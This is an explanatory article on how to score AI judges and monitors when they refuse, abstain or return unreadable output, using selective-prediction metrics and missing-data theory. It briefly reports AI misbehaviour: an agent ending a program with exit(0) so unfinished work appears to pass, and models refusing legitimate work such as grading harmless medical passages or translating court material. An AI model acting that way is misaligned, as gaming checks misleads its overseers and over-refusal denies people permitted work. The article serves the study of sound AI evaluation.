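# Accounting for abstentions and refusals when scoring AI overseers and evaluators

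## What does it mean for an AI judge to give no verdict?

An AI judge is a model that checks, grades or monitors the output of another AI system. Most judges are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An evaluator gives the judge one text, or two to compare, and tells it what to decide. The judge then returns a verdict, which is a label from a short list, such as YES or NO, a rating from 1 to 5, or "harmful" or "safe". Judges cost far less than human readers, and the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes them as a cornerstone of how developers evaluate and improve AI systems.

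On benchmarks, judges grade answers that cannot simply be checked against an answer key, such as summaries or open-ended advice. In safety testing, they label outputs as harmful or safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) calls this a common practice, alongside the use of classifiers such as Llama Guard that are trained only for safety labelling. Judges also monitor agents, AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out longer tasks. In one example from *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads an agent's coding session and looks for the command exit(0), which ends a program and reports success, and can make unfinished work appear to have passed.

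Sometimes the judge returns nothing that the evaluation software can use, and the software usually averages the labels it did receive. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviewed 24 recent papers on LLM judges and found that some teams excluded such items, others counted them as one of the valid labels, and almost none presented this as a deliberate choice.

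### Scoring a judge, and using one

A missing verdict does different damage depending on what the evaluator is trying to learn.

To measure how good the judge is, the evaluator needs items whose true labels she already has. Yang and colleagues built such a set for judges that monitor misbehaviour. It contains 1,505 samples in which a model misbehaves, each paired with a harmless sample from the same task, for 3,010 in all. They ran 22 models on the set and compared the answers with the labels. If a judge skips such an item, the evaluator still knows whether it was harmful, so she can count how many harmful items received no verdict. But she doesn't know what label the judge would have given, if there is such a label.

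Now suppose the evaluator uses the judge to measure how often a chatbot or agent (the tested system) fails. Usually nobody has labelled the system's outputs by hand, since avoiding that work was the reason to use a judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* studies judges without reference labels because real safety evaluations may well run that way. The verdict is then the only measurement of each item, so when it is missing, she cannot tell from her results whether the system failed on that item or gave a good answer.

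A team often scores a judge on labelled data, decides it is accurate enough, and then trusts its counts on unlabelled data. If the accuracy figure leaves out the items the judge skipped, it can lead the team to trust a later failure rate that leaves out its own skipped items.

### Refusal, abstention and malformed output

Non-verdicts come in three kinds, with different causes.

A refusal happens when the judge, or a safety layer that its provider runs around it, declines to process an item. For example, an evaluator who asks a judge to rate a chatbot's reply to a question about breaking into a computer network might get back an empty message with a marker showing that the request was declined. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* warns that such a refusal arrives as a successful response (HTTP code 200), not an error. Refused items in a batch job also have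 the status "succeeded", so an evaluator who watches only error rates will miss refusals. A safety classifier can also interrupt the model while it is writing, so a refused response may contain a few words of text.

An abstention is an answer the evaluator has allowed in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch describe judges that mark each point of a grading rubric as MET or UNMET, but may answer CANNOT_ASSESS if the submission contains too little information. For example, a judge might abstain if it has to check whether a report's figures match its appendix and the appendix is not attached. An evaluator can also impose abstention from outside, by withholding any verdict whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Projects label abstentions differently, and Rao and Callison-Burch list IDK, ABSTAIN and, confusingly, REFUSE as equivalents.

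Output is malformed when the judge returns a reply that the software cannot read as any allowed label. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked judges whether a statement was factually correct, allowing only YES or NO, and one judge answered "UNCLEAR" several times. That answer would have been an abstention if the instruction had offered UNCLEAR as an option. The evaluator's settings can also cause malformed output. If the word limit is too low, a judge that tends to open with a preamble is cut off before it gives a verdict, and the software records the fragment as the answer.

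Whether a missing verdict is classified as a refusal depends on what the software looks for. Bellibatlu and colleagues count only refusals that the provider itself flags, and providers use different flags: "refusal" at Anthropic, "content_filter" at services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" at Google. Software that recognises only one provider's flag would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider. Even a complete list of flags can miss refusals, because Anthropic notes that a model may decline in ordinary text with no special marker. Under a flag-only rule, a judge's response that explains why it will not rate an item is counted as malformed.

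It matters whether a missing verdict is a refusal or malformed output, because the remedies differ. A clearer instruction or a more tolerant parser may fix malformed output, but neither will do much for a refusal. According to Anthropic, sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. In one set of 1,000 calls to a single judge, Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting all 417 non-verdicts as format failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that the provider did not refuse, the rate is 22.4%, which is still high.

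### Whose refusal?

Most research on refusal in language models examines whether the tested system turns down requests it should turn down, and whether it also turns down harmless ones. A typical case is *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), which examines models that translate and summarise text for criminal courts, where the material is often unpleasant but the work is legitimate. Three LLM judges read each output and voted on whether the model had declined the task. They found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries, and agreed with one another almost perfectly. "Refused" in that study is a verdict the judges gave on another model's output, whereas a judge that itself refuses gives no verdict.

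*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), a report on a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese, includes both kinds. The team trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and by an automatic count it refused 97.2% of 218 such requests that it had not seen in training. These are refusals by the system being tested, and here they are the desired result.

The team also ran a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a benchmark on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. Its safety category has six prompts. The judge, Anthropic's model Claude, would not score two of them, whatever the tested model had written. The software averaged the remaining four scores, and the published report did not show that two were missing. When Menezes and colleagues searched their older files, they found the same gap in all eight earlier sets of results from this benchmark.

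The judge refused the same two prompts for all six models in the comparison, so every model was scored on the same four prompts. The models can still be ranked on those four, though that is a small sample. But the average no longer covers the full safety category, and readers can't use it to learn how a model handles the two missing prompts. The problem would be worse if the refusals depended on the tested model's reply. The judge might then score bland answers but decline to score more alarming ones, and each model's average would cover a different set of prompts.

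### Coverage, accuracy, recall and false alarms

The standard notation comes from selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that can decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) splits such a system into two functions. The classifier $f$ assigns a label to an item $x$. The selection function $g$ equals 1 if the system outputs that label and 0 if it answers "don't know". The true label is $y$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

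Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict:

$$\phi = E[g(x)]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among those items alone:

$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Selective accuracy is $1-R$. On a finite test set, averages over the items replace the expectations, so coverage is the fraction of items that receive a verdict, and selective accuracy is the fraction of verdicts that are correct. Each item without a verdict lowers coverage but does not affect selective accuracy.

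This literature assumes that abstentions follow a rule designed to avoid errors, which does not always hold for AI judges. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose $g$ by setting a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the system abstains on the items it would probably get wrong. When a provider's safety layer blocks a judge, the evaluator has not chosen the abstention, and the block may depend more on the item's topic than on how hard the item is to label. The formulas still apply, but low coverage need not mean that the judge abstained on the items it was likely to get wrong.

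Another weakness of accuracy, selective or not, is that it treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equal mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. If a tenth of all items are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is 90% accurate but catches none of the harmful items. Safety evaluators therefore report the two errors separately. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is one minus recall, alongside the false-alarm rate. Reporting both is useful because, among their judges, those that missed less often raised more false alarms.

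In symbols, let $TP$ be the number of harmful items the judge flags and $FN$ the number it clears as safe. Let $FP$ be the number of harmless items it flags and $TN$ the number it clears. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

These standard textbook formulas assume that every item has a verdict. Yang and colleagues define a miss as a misbehaving sample that the judge classifies as benign. If the judge returns nothing on a misbehaving sample, that sample is neither a hit nor a miss, so the fraction excludes it. Yang and colleagues chose a binary set-up to keep the labels clean, and they say that real monitoring need not be binary.

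To give the skipped items a place, let $U_h$ be the number of harmful items without a verdict and $U_s$ the number of harmless ones. Recall then has two versions:

$$\text{recall on answered items} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{recall over all harmful items} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN+U_h}$$

The false-alarm rate also has two versions, one with $U_s$ added to its denominator and one without. If the judge answers everything, the two versions are equal. Otherwise, a "recall of 90%" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says which denominator she used.

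### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an AI judge reads 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and should label each one harmful or safe. People have already established that 100 of the transcripts are harmful and 900 are safe. The judge gives no verdict on 60 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged as harmful | Cleared as safe | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 54 | 6 | 40 | 100 |
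| Harmless transcripts | 44 | 836 | 20 | 900 |
| All transcripts | 98 | 842 | 60 | 1,000 |

The judge gave verdicts on 940 of the 1,000 transcripts, so coverage is 94.0%. Of those verdicts, 890 (54 + 836) were correct, so selective accuracy is 890/940, or 94.7%. The false alarm rate also looks low, at 5.0% of the harmless transcripts with a verdict (44/880) and 4.9% of all harmless transcripts (44/900). An evaluator who saw only these figures would probably be willing to deploy the judge.

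Recall on answered items supports her. The judge gave a verdict on 60 harmful transcripts and flagged 54 of them, which is 90%. But the set contained 100 harmful transcripts, so recall over the full set is 54%. Both figures are correct and come from the same row of the table. They differ only because the second includes the 40 harmful transcripts on which the judge gave no verdict.

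## How often do AI judges refuse or abstain, and on what material?

The judge in the running example gave no verdict on 6% of all transcripts but on 40% of the harmful ones. Few real measurements exist, and the rates range from zero to more than 95%. Most judges never refuse on most material. A few refuse a large share of the items on one topic, and how often a judge abstains depends heavily on what the evaluator shows it.

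### Medical research passages

The most detailed count of refusals comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, who tested whether rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdict. They ran 25 judges on four tasks in English: deciding whether a statement was correct, rating the coherence of a summary, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two chatbot replies. The relevance task used passages from TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 documents that human assessors graded for relevance to particular topics.

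Each judge saw 250 pairs of passages. Every pair appeared under two wordings of the instruction and in both orders, which makes 1,000 calls per judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of its calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. (Sonnet's are the 1,000 calls broken down earlier, and the 249 refusals among them would be 24.9%. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not explain the small gap, and 24.7% is the rate they report.)

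None of the other 22 judges refused a relevance item, and neither Sonnet nor Opus refused anything on the other three tasks. The average refusal rate on the relevance task across all 25 judges is about 1.2%, far from the rate of any judge that refused.

These refusals are surprising because the judge had only the harmless task of saying which of two passages better matched a query. The three Claude models received identical prompts, so the refusals must depend partly on how each model, or the filter around it, treats the material. A filter meant to catch requests about dangerous biology might react to passages about a virus, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test this.

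The refusals also seem to cluster on particular items. All three Claude judges answered 187 of the 250 items under both wordings. If Sonnet had refused a quarter of its calls at random, it would have answered at most about 141 items under both. So something in the items probably triggers most of the refusals.

The team's software first checks for the provider's refusal flag, then looks for one of the allowed labels. It never assigns a malformed reply to the nearest label. It stores the text of these replies and the provider's original flag so other researchers can recheck the coding.

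Malformed output was much more widespread than refusal. On the relevance task, 21 of the 25 judges produced some. The rate was 9.2% for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and 8.2% for Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B, neither of which refused anything. Sonnet did worst on the chatbot replies, where 43.2% of the output it produced before the team's API credit ran out was malformed. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the gaps in this experiment.

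### Safety prompts

In Menezes and colleagues' Portuguese benchmark, the Claude judge's refusals removed two of the six safety prompts. On the other four, the two best models averaged 9.00 and 9.75 out of 10, a total difference of three points across four answers. Menezes and colleagues say that four items are too few to separate the two models. Their reporting software now prints the number of scored items beside each average and counts the judge's refusals for each model.

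These refusals also came with the provider's refusal flag, and they depended on the prompt rather than the answer. Six prompts are far too few to estimate how often Claude refuses safety material in general, but they show that a judge can refuse an item every time it appears.

A much larger study of judges on harmful material gives no refusal rate. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models as judges, with five judge prompt designs. Their 534 labelled items include outputs that encourage physical harm, explain illegal acts or contain malicious code. They had to drop three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful. Some of the remaining judges, particularly Llama 3.3 70B but also GPT-4o and Gemini, occasionally refused. Biskupski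 and Kleber counted those refusals as format errors.

Most of the 12 judges in Biskupski and Kleber's final round returned readable output about 99% of the time, so refusals among those judges were probably rare. But these 12 had already passed several rounds of selection. The three blocked models were no longer included, so the final figures don't show how often filters had stopped them. Leaving out the models that refuse most can make a comparison look almost free of refusals. The first round couldn't have caught refusals either, because it tested output format on 15 items about damage to a company's brand, chosen because they contained nothing offensive that might make a judge reject the task.

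The evidence on judge refusals is therefore limited. The two studies that count them found them only in Claude models, but this does not show that other companies' models refuse less. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no OpenAI judge, and Biskupski and Kleber lost three of their OpenAI judges to filters. The models that refused in the relevance task are not the newest, and a provider can change its filters at any time.

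None of these studies reports separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless items, both of which an evaluator needs to calculate recall over all harmful items. The relevance passages have no harm labels, and the Portuguese benchmark has too few prompts. Biskupski and Kleber had suitable labels but did not count refusals separately from other format errors.

### When the evaluator allows abstention

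Abstention is easier to study, because the evaluator can add it as an option and count how often judges choose it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) did this for both physicians and models. Five language models each answered 3,800 exam-style medical questions in German, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine AI judges then marked the answers as correct, incorrect or "abstain". The instructions reserved "abstain" for cases where the rater lacked the expertise to judge with confidence. Each AI judge rated every answer, while the physicians shared the work between them. The software allowed the AI judges to return only these three labels.

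The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. On the questions they found easiest, the median physician abstained on 2.68% of answers, compared with 13.74% on the hardest. A quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of answers to the hardest questions.

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 ratings each. On a subset of 200 questions that all ten physicians had rated, Gemini 3 Flash matched the physicians' majority view on 87.8% of answers, so it gave a definite label that differed from theirs on about one answer in eight.

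The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B (6.41% of answers) and Qwen3-4B (4.23%), also agreed least with the physicians. Their abstentions did not follow question difficulty as the physicians' did. Qwen3-4B abstained on 4.86% of answers to the easiest questions and 3.62% of answers to the hardest. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the physicians' pattern, but it abstained on only 1.38% of answers to the hardest questions.

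Philipp and colleagues qualify this result in three ways. A judge that never abstains may still have some internal sign of doubt that it does not turn into an abstention. The judges, like the physicians, could see a reference answer, which may have reduced the need for expertise. And the physicians agreed poorly on which questions were hard, so the difficulty levels are rough. Still, Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, so a hospital that sent only its abstentions to a doctor for review would send none.

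Judges abstain much more when something obvious is missing. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) studied judges that score an answer to a question about an image. They damaged the input and checked whether the score changed as it should. In the main experiment, the judge had to give a score from 1 to 10. They then repeated the experiment with three judges, which could also answer N/A if the evidence was insufficient or contradictory. The table shows how often each judge answered N/A.

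| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Image replaced with a black one | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question and image both removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Image replaced with an unrelated one | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Average, including four harmless changes | 17.2% | 26.1% | 6.5% |

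The judges answered N/A in at most 0.5% of cases after the four harmless changes, such as altering the look of an image without changing its meaning, so they rarely abstained when they had the information they needed. But the high abstention rates in the table are still lower than they should be. A judge cannot know whether an answer is right without the question, yet GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL still gave a score in almost half of the cases where the question was removed. When only the image was missing, they scored the great majority of cases.

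In one example from the main experiment, a model had answered a question about numbers along a spiral drawing. When Lee and colleagues replaced the drawing with a black image, the judge GPT-5.1 still gave the answer 10 out of 10, and its explanation described the numbers on the spiral. The judge had no N/A option in that run, but it could have given a low score.

Abstaining is not always the better response to a damaged input. When the question and answer are unrelated, the judge has enough evidence to give a low score because the answer fails to address the question. GPT-5 mini gave a low score every time, while Qwen3-VL chose N/A in 22.6% of such cases.

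The German and image studies found very different abstention rates, although both gave judges the same kind of option. Philipp and colleagues provided the full input, so judges had to recognize when they lacked the knowledge to assess it. Lee and colleagues removed part of the input, which is easier to notice. An evaluator who wants a judge to abstain on difficult cases therefore can't infer much from a high abstention rate on blank inputs.

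### What triggers a refusal

Missing evidence explains many abstentions, but refusals have other causes. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a judge that works on harmful material must read such requests or the replies to them. The person running the evaluation only asks for a label, which is harmless, but the harmful text is in the same prompt, and the model may react to it as if it were the request.

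*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Rewriting differs from judging, but both can involve giving a model offensive text for a legitimate purpose. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 3.7% of the posts in one collection and 32.5% in another. The second collection contained many more names of ethnic, religious and other social groups, which the researchers think led the models to overestimate how harmful the posts were.

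If judges behave similarly, a refusal rate measured on one set of items cannot be assumed to hold for another, even with the same judge and task. A team that checks its judge on general offensive language could find a different refusal rate when it moves to attacks on particular groups.

Provider filters also sometimes block material that few people would expect, and the evaluator cannot see what triggers them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 well-known moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two dilemmas about veterinary care triggered refusals at some providers but not others, and Huang had to analyse them separately. These refusals came from the tested systems, but a judge from the same provider may well be subject to similar filters.

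The same experiment also shows a good way to record such cases. Some models gave their decisions in free text, and a judge labelled what each model had decided. The judge could answer that a model had made no clear commitment, and Huang recorded refusals on policy grounds separately, so a model that made no clear decision was not counted as refusing to discuss the subject.

The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Biskupski and Kleber found that refusals caused format errors especially often with their basic prompt, which only states the task. A longer prompt with detailed criteria may make it clearer that the model should assess the harmful text and not act on it, though they did not test this explanation. But with a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges with 32 billion parameters or fewer returned correctly formatted output on only 74% to 85% of the jailbreak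 items, in which someone tries to trick a model into breaking its rules. An evaluator who changes the prompt to avoid refusals may therefore get malformed replies instead.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose measuring how much wording affects refusal by comparing a judge's responses to each item under the two versions of the instruction. The *consistent refusal rate* is the share of items the judge refused under both versions, and the *refusal discordance rate* is the share it refused under exactly one. Suppose a judge sees 100 items under two wordings, refuses 10 items both times and refuses 5 more under one wording only. Its consistent refusal rate is 10% and its discordance rate is 5%. The ordinary refusal rate, 25 of 200 calls or 12.5%, would not show that different wording could have avoided the refusals on 5 of the items.

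A nonzero discordance rate complicates comparisons between two prompts. If a new wording makes the judge refuse some difficult items, the judge's accuracy on the remaining items may rise even though its judgement has not improved. For the same reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues add worst-case bounds to the scores they compute from answered items.

Prompt wording also affected how often output was malformed. On the relevance task, 32.7% of Sonnet's outputs were malformed under one version of the instructions and 12.2% under the other. Two of the five templates for this task did not clearly require a one-word answer, which probably explains part of the difference.

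### Telling a refusal from an answer

Provider flags do not catch a judge that declines in ordinary text, so many researchers also search replies for phrases such as "I cannot help". This search is easy to run, but it often misclassifies answers as refusals. The audits below mostly checked replies from the systems being tested, but an evaluator who used the same method on a judge's output would face the same errors.

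In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a filter of this kind flagged 67 replies to one set of questions, and a hand check confirmed 63 of them as refusals, a precision of 94%. The other four were substantive answers of 495 to 1,353 characters that happened to contain one of the phrases in the middle. Going by the filter alone, three models refused, but every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1. The filter had flagged just one reply each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and both were false alarms.

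Some filters are less accurate at detecting refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals to people who defend computer networks, compared its phrase search with the majority view of three human readers on 200 replies. The two agreed on 80%, and the search found more refusals than the readers did, so the researchers treat their refusal rates as upper bounds. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses patterns that also match advice to consult a therapist or an ethicist, which a model can give while still answering the question.

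These errors could be worse for judges than for chatbots, because a judge on safety material often has to explain its verdict and may quote the reply it is assessing. For example, a judge might write, "The assistant said 'I cannot help with that', so the reply is safe." A phrase search would record this clear verdict as a refusal. Such errors would fall mainly on items where the tested system had refused, so they would remove many of that system's safe replies from the results.

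Phrase searches miss refusals too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a detector that checks only how a reply begins. It missed 715 of 8,512 refusals, or 8.4%, partly because some replies open with words like "I can help" and decline later. The miss rate varied from about 2.5% for one model to 20% for another, so such a detector could make two models that refuse equally often appear to have quite different refusal rates. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe also misses the curly one that OpenAI's o3 uses, and *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* had to correct for this in 134 records.

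A phrase search can work well if the task is narrow enough. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) gave models problems with no valid answer, and an early version of the experiment searched the replies for words such as "undefined" and "no solution". Only 4 of 751 flagged replies were false alarms. Those words have a fairly fixed meaning in that setting, whereas "cannot" does not in a long explanation of a verdict.

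Another option is a model trained or instructed to recognise refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with WildGuard, a safety classifier, and found that WildGuard agreed better with human readers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) also favours a model over keywords. Its researchers asked models to edit social media posts, some of them hateful, then filtered out refusals by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether the returned text could itself be a social media post. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it could not, so a post that moralised was kept. For an AI judge, the equivalent question would be whether the reply contains a usable verdict. However, the detecting model is itself a judge and may fail to give a verdict on the same material.

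Papers differ on what should count as a refusal, and better detectors cannot settle the question. Sometimes a model asks for more information instead of answering. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts such replies as "soft refusals", while *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts them as ambiguous when the request was harmless but incomplete. When a judge asks for the text it is supposed to grade, the evaluation software may be at fault for sending an empty field. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes mixed replies, in which models say they cannot help and then supply other harmful content. Its human annotators found fewer than 1% of replies ambiguous, but in the WildGuard comparison, people who read harder examples disagreed with one another on roughly 5% to 10%.

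Small error rates in detecting refusals matter because refusals are usually rare. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 replies and refuses 100 of them. A detector that finds 90 of the refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies will flag 189 replies, and 99 of those, more than half, will be answers. An evaluator can find these errors by reading the flagged replies, but finding missed refusals also requires checking some of the replies that the detector passed. Menezes and colleagues read the six replies to harmful requests that their detector had not marked as refusals, and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording.

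## When can missing verdicts be ignored?

After counting a judge's non-verdicts, an evaluator has to decide how to handle them. The easiest option is to leave those items out and average the rest. Whether this is misleading depends on why the verdicts are missing and what the average is meant to measure.

Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI judges existed. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were missing at random and ignored what caused the gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a researcher may do this. The practice continues in economics, where nearly 40% of top papers report missing data and about 70% of those drop the affected observations, according to a survey cited by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with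 Missing Data*.

### Three classes of missingness

For a single item, such as a transcript, the *response indicator* $R$ equals 1 if the judge gives a verdict and 0 if it does not. Let $X$ be all the information, such as topic and length, that the evaluator has on record for every item, including the skipped ones. Let $Z$ be the quantity she wants to average but sees only when $R=1$, such as whether the transcript is harmful or whether the judge labels it correctly.

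Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a verdict is the same for every item:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Z) = P(R=1)$$

They are *missing at random* if the chance may vary with the recorded information, but not with $Z$ among items whose records are alike:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Z) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

They are *missing not at random* if the chance still varies with $Z$ among items with the same $X$.

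Verdicts lost to server timeouts are missing completely at random only if the timeouts have nothing to do with the items. If long transcripts time out more often and agents misbehave more in long sessions, harmful transcripts will lose their verdicts more often. When money runs out partway through, the order of the items can matter too. Bellibatlu and colleagues exhausted their API credit during the chatbot-reply task, with 44 of 260 comparisons done for Claude Sonnet and 170 for Claude Opus. The completed comparisons would be a random sample if the software had shuffled all 260 first, but not if it had worked through them subject by subject. The team reported no sensitivity estimate for either judge on that task.

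Suppose a judge refuses half of all transcripts about hacking and no others, and which hacking transcripts it refuses is unrelated to harm. The verdicts are then missing at random, and the evaluator can adjust for the pattern because she has recorded every transcript's topic. If the judge instead refuses the hacking transcripts in which the agent does the most damage, the verdicts are missing not at random, because transcripts with the same recorded topic have different chances of a verdict depending on the damage.

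Whether verdicts are missing at random depends on the evaluator's records as well as on the judge. If another source gave her a damage score for every transcript, and refusals depended only on topic and that score, the same verdicts would be missing at random.

Rubin's own definition of "missing at random" concerns a whole data set. It requires the probability of the observed pattern of gaps to be "the same for all possible values of the missing data", given the data that the researcher did observe (quoted in Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*). Seaman and colleagues found that later authors often meant a stronger condition, that this must hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. They presume that Little and Rubin also mean the stronger version in their standard textbook on missing data, although the notation there is ambiguous. The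 formulas above also express the stronger version, for items that the judge handles independently of one another.

Because of this difference, the statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed about a data set with no gaps at all. The AI equivalent would be a judge that sometimes refuses very harmful transcripts but happens to answer all 50 in a pilot. Under Rubin's definition the pilot has no problem and its results need no correction, but under the stronger definition it does have one, because the judge could refuse the very harmful transcripts in a second run. An evaluator who describes only the pilot can use Rubin's definition, but one who predicts how the judge will score in later runs needs the stronger one.

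### Sorting the running example by topic

In the running example, the judge gave a verdict on 60% of the harmful transcripts and 97.8% of the harmless ones. If random timeouts had caused all 60 missing verdicts, both figures would be close to the overall 94%, and about 6 harmful transcripts would lack verdicts instead of 40. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large, so these verdicts are not missing completely at random.

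They could still be missing at random. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 transcripts are about hacking, and the judge skips half of them regardless of harm:

| Topic | Harmful, verdict | Harmful, no verdict | Harmless, verdict | Harmless, no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Everything else | 20 | 0 | 860 | 0 | 880 |
| All transcripts | 60 | 40 | 880 | 20 | 1,000 |

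The bottom row matches the original example. The judge skips harmful transcripts more often only because most of them are about hacking.

Now suppose the evaluator wants to know what share of all transcripts is harmful. To set judge errors aside for now, assume she knows the true label of every transcript with a verdict and of no others. Of those 940 transcripts, 60 (6.4%) are harmful, but the true share across all transcripts is 10%. The judge gave verdicts on only half of the hacking transcripts, so she can correct the estimate by counting each of those verdicts twice. That gives 80 harmful hacking transcripts and 20 other harmful ones, or 100 in 1,000, which matches the true share.

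This repair needs some answered items in every topic. Statisticians call the general condition *positivity*, meaning that every kind of item must have some chance of a verdict. Menezes and colleagues' Portuguese benchmark did not meet it. Refusal there depended only on the prompt, which the team had recorded, so the scores meet the definition of missing at random. But the two refused prompts had no scores, so there was nothing to count twice. An evaluator could estimate those scores from the other four prompts only by assuming that models behave similarly on all six.

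### What "ignorable" means

Statisticians call missingness *ignorable* when an analysis leads to the same conclusions whether or not it models the cause of the gaps. The conditions depend on the type of analysis. Rubin's best-known result concerns methods based on the likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of an unknown quantity fits the data.

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknowns about the transcripts, such as the harm rate in each topic, and let $\phi$ stand for the unknowns about the refusals. The model for the transcripts is $f_\theta$, and the model for the pattern of gaps $r$ is $g_\phi$. Nobody has seen the missing values, so the full likelihood adds up over everything they could have been:

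$$L(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{z_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(x, z_{\text{obs}}, z_{\text{mis}})\; g_\phi(r \mid x, z_{\text{obs}}, z_{\text{mis}})$$

If the data are missing at random, $g_\phi$ does not depend on $z_{\text{mis}}$ and can move outside the sum:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=g_\phi(r \mid x, z_{\text{obs}})\;\sum_{z_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(x, z_{\text{obs}}, z_{\text{mis}})$$

The first factor no longer contains $\theta$, so it doesn't affect which harm rates fit best. The evaluator can drop it and estimate those rates without modeling the refusals.

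Rubin adds that $\theta$ and $\phi$ must be *distinct*, so that knowing one puts no limit on the other. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator's prior beliefs about the two must be independent. This condition would fail if, for instance, a provider tuned its filter to block a share of traffic equal to the harm rate. The number of refusals would then carry information about harm, which the evaluator would lose by dropping the first factor.

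The name "ignorable" can mislead, because the evaluator still needs the skipped items. Their topics are part of $x$. In the hacking example, let $\tau$ be the share of transcripts about hacking, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the harm rates for hacking and for everything else. The likelihood that ignores refusals is proportional to

$$\tau^{120}(1-\tau)^{880}\; p_1^{40}(1-p_1)^{20}\; p_2^{20}(1-p_2)^{860}$$

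The best-fitting values are $\tau = 0.12$, $p_1 = 40/60$ and $p_2 = 20/880$. The overall harm rate is then $0.12 \times 0.667 + 0.88 \times 0.0227$, or 10%, the same as the reweighted figure. The exponents 120 and 880 include the 60 transcripts without a verdict.

A plain average over answered items does not use those topics, so it gives 6.4% on the same data. It is safe in general only under a stricter condition. For claims about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples, such as its bias, Rubin required both that the missing data be missing at random and that the observed data be "observed at random". Seaman and colleagues explain that together these conditions amount to missing completely at random, for the pattern of missing data that occurred.

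Maximum likelihood estimates keep their usual properties over repeated samples if the data meet the stronger version of missing at random and the parameters are distinct. Seaman and colleagues warn that some software computes standard errors by averaging over data sets that might have occurred, which can give wrong results unless the data are missing completely at random. They recommend computing standard errors from the observed data instead.

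Ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model that the analyst assumes. An evaluator who writes "we assume the verdicts are missing at random" makes the refusals ignorable in her model, but the judge's actual refusals may not satisfy that assumption.

### How far off is the average?

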